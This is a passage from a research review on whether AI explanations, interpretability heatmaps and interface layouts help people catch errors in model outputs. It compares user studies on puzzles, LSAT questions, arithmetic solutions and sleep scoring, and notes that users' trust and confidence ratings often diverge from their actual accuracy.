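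Explanations also didn't help on the puzzles as they had on the LSAT questions. Students with model-written explanations corrected 16.2% of the wrong puzzle answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences weren't quite statistically significant. The puzzles and the LSAT questions also used different models, so the type of task may not explain the contrast. Still, explanations that help people check a legal argument may not help them check a scan.

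One group saw heatmaps of the puzzle images. The researchers made these by covering small parts of an image and recording how the model's score for its answer changed. This method requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so it is black-box assistance, even though a heatmap may look like a view inside the model.

### The same solution in a better layout

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* that the layout of an explanation can matter even without new information from a model's internals. They had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school arithmetic problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom from the number and size of its tiles. Each student saw nine solutions with planted errors and one that was correct.

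One group read the solution as plain text. For the other groups, a Claude model turned the same steps into an interactive display with a summary of the problem and a fixed colour for each variable. The displays showed highlighted text, lines of simple code, or boxes joined by arrows.

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
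| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Every group saw an explanation, but here the explanation is also the output under review, so the plain-text group is close to an unaided baseline for undergraduates. The mix of items is the weaker part of the design. Someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have been right 90% of the time, more often than any group. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

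Finding the wrong step is a better test because that blanket answer doesn't help. Students with the diagram did 19 points better on this measure than those with plain text. The gain is large, but Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, and it can't be correct for all three. The model that made the displays also received text in which the wrong step was labelled, so the more elaborate displays may contain hints.

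Even part of that gain could badly distort a test of an interpretability tool if the doctors without the tool had a plainer screen.

### The missing combination

A direct test of interpretability tools for expert oversight would need domain experts, information from a language model's internals, and a comparison group of unaided reviewers. The table shows which of these each experiment had.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Comparison | Source of the help |
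|---|---|---|---|
| Pafla and colleagues | Crowd workers | People who saw only the answer | Internals of a small language model, or text |
| Kraft and colleagues | Professional sleep scorers | Their own manual pass | Internals of a model of sleep signals |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Students | Students who saw only the answer | Text and output probabilities |
| Cohen and colleagues, group study of puzzles | Students | Students without AI, and students who saw only the answer | Text, output probabilities and heatmaps made from outputs |
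| Zhou and colleagues | Undergraduates | Students who read plain text | A new layout of the same text |

None of these experiments combined experts, a language model and help drawn from the model's internals. Two used internals: the sleep study, which had experts, and the question-answering study, which had a language model. The sleep scorers benefited mostly from suggestions about where to look for arousals, which came from the AI's output. The crowd workers got a map of influential words, which doesn't show whether an answer is true. A probe that warns of a likely error would be a different kind of help from either, so the two results together are a poor guide to its effect on experts.

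Whether such a warning helps depends on both the signal and the reader. Wen and colleagues tried a probe on unintended errors, but it did little better than guessing, so even an attentive expert would have gained little from it. In *AuditBench*, the AI auditor sometimes had good evidence but misread it. If a trial with experts finds no benefit, the cause could be either a weak signal or a misreading of a good one.

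### Liking a tool and catching errors

These studies show why people's opinions of a tool can't replace a list of errors, even though opinions are much easier to collect. The sleep scorers rated their trust in the white-box AI at 8.8 out of 10, their trust in the black-box version at 7.3, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. All eight said the explanations helped them check suggestions, yet AI help didn't improve their F1 against the consensus. These scorers may also have been unusually well disposed towards AI, since many of the experts the researchers approached declined, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or that they would give away their expertise.

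In the question-answering study, participants rated highlights made by people 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than highlights from integrated gradients. But the group shown the integrated gradients highlights judged more answers correctly. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the less helpful highlights made participants examine the answers more carefully.

Across that study, people who trusted the AI more made fewer correct judgments, with a correlation of −0.38. Trust may not have made them careless, because they rated it after judging all eight answers, and those who had noticed several errors had good reason to rate it lower. Distrust also helps much more when half the answers are wrong than when errors are rare.

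A separate puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues distinguished confidence from accuracy more clearly. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after seeing each.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

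The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. If the researchers had asked only how sure the students felt, they would have credited the explanation with the improvement.

People's ratings of an aid sometimes match how much it helps them. In the LSAT study, students rated the model's explanations highest, and those explanations also helped them most. But they trusted the display of probabilities slightly more than the experts' explanations, even though accuracy was 47.0% with the probabilities and 55.5% with the experts' explanations.

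One sleep scorer thought that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but had the lowest F1 of the eight scorers with its help. This scorer found 75 of the 76 arousals in the consensus, up from 56 alone, but made 236 false marks, up from 156. In the condition with black-box help from the start, the same scorer checked only the AI's suggestions and finished in five minutes. The arousal count from that session was the most accurate in that condition, because the AI happened to do well on that patient.
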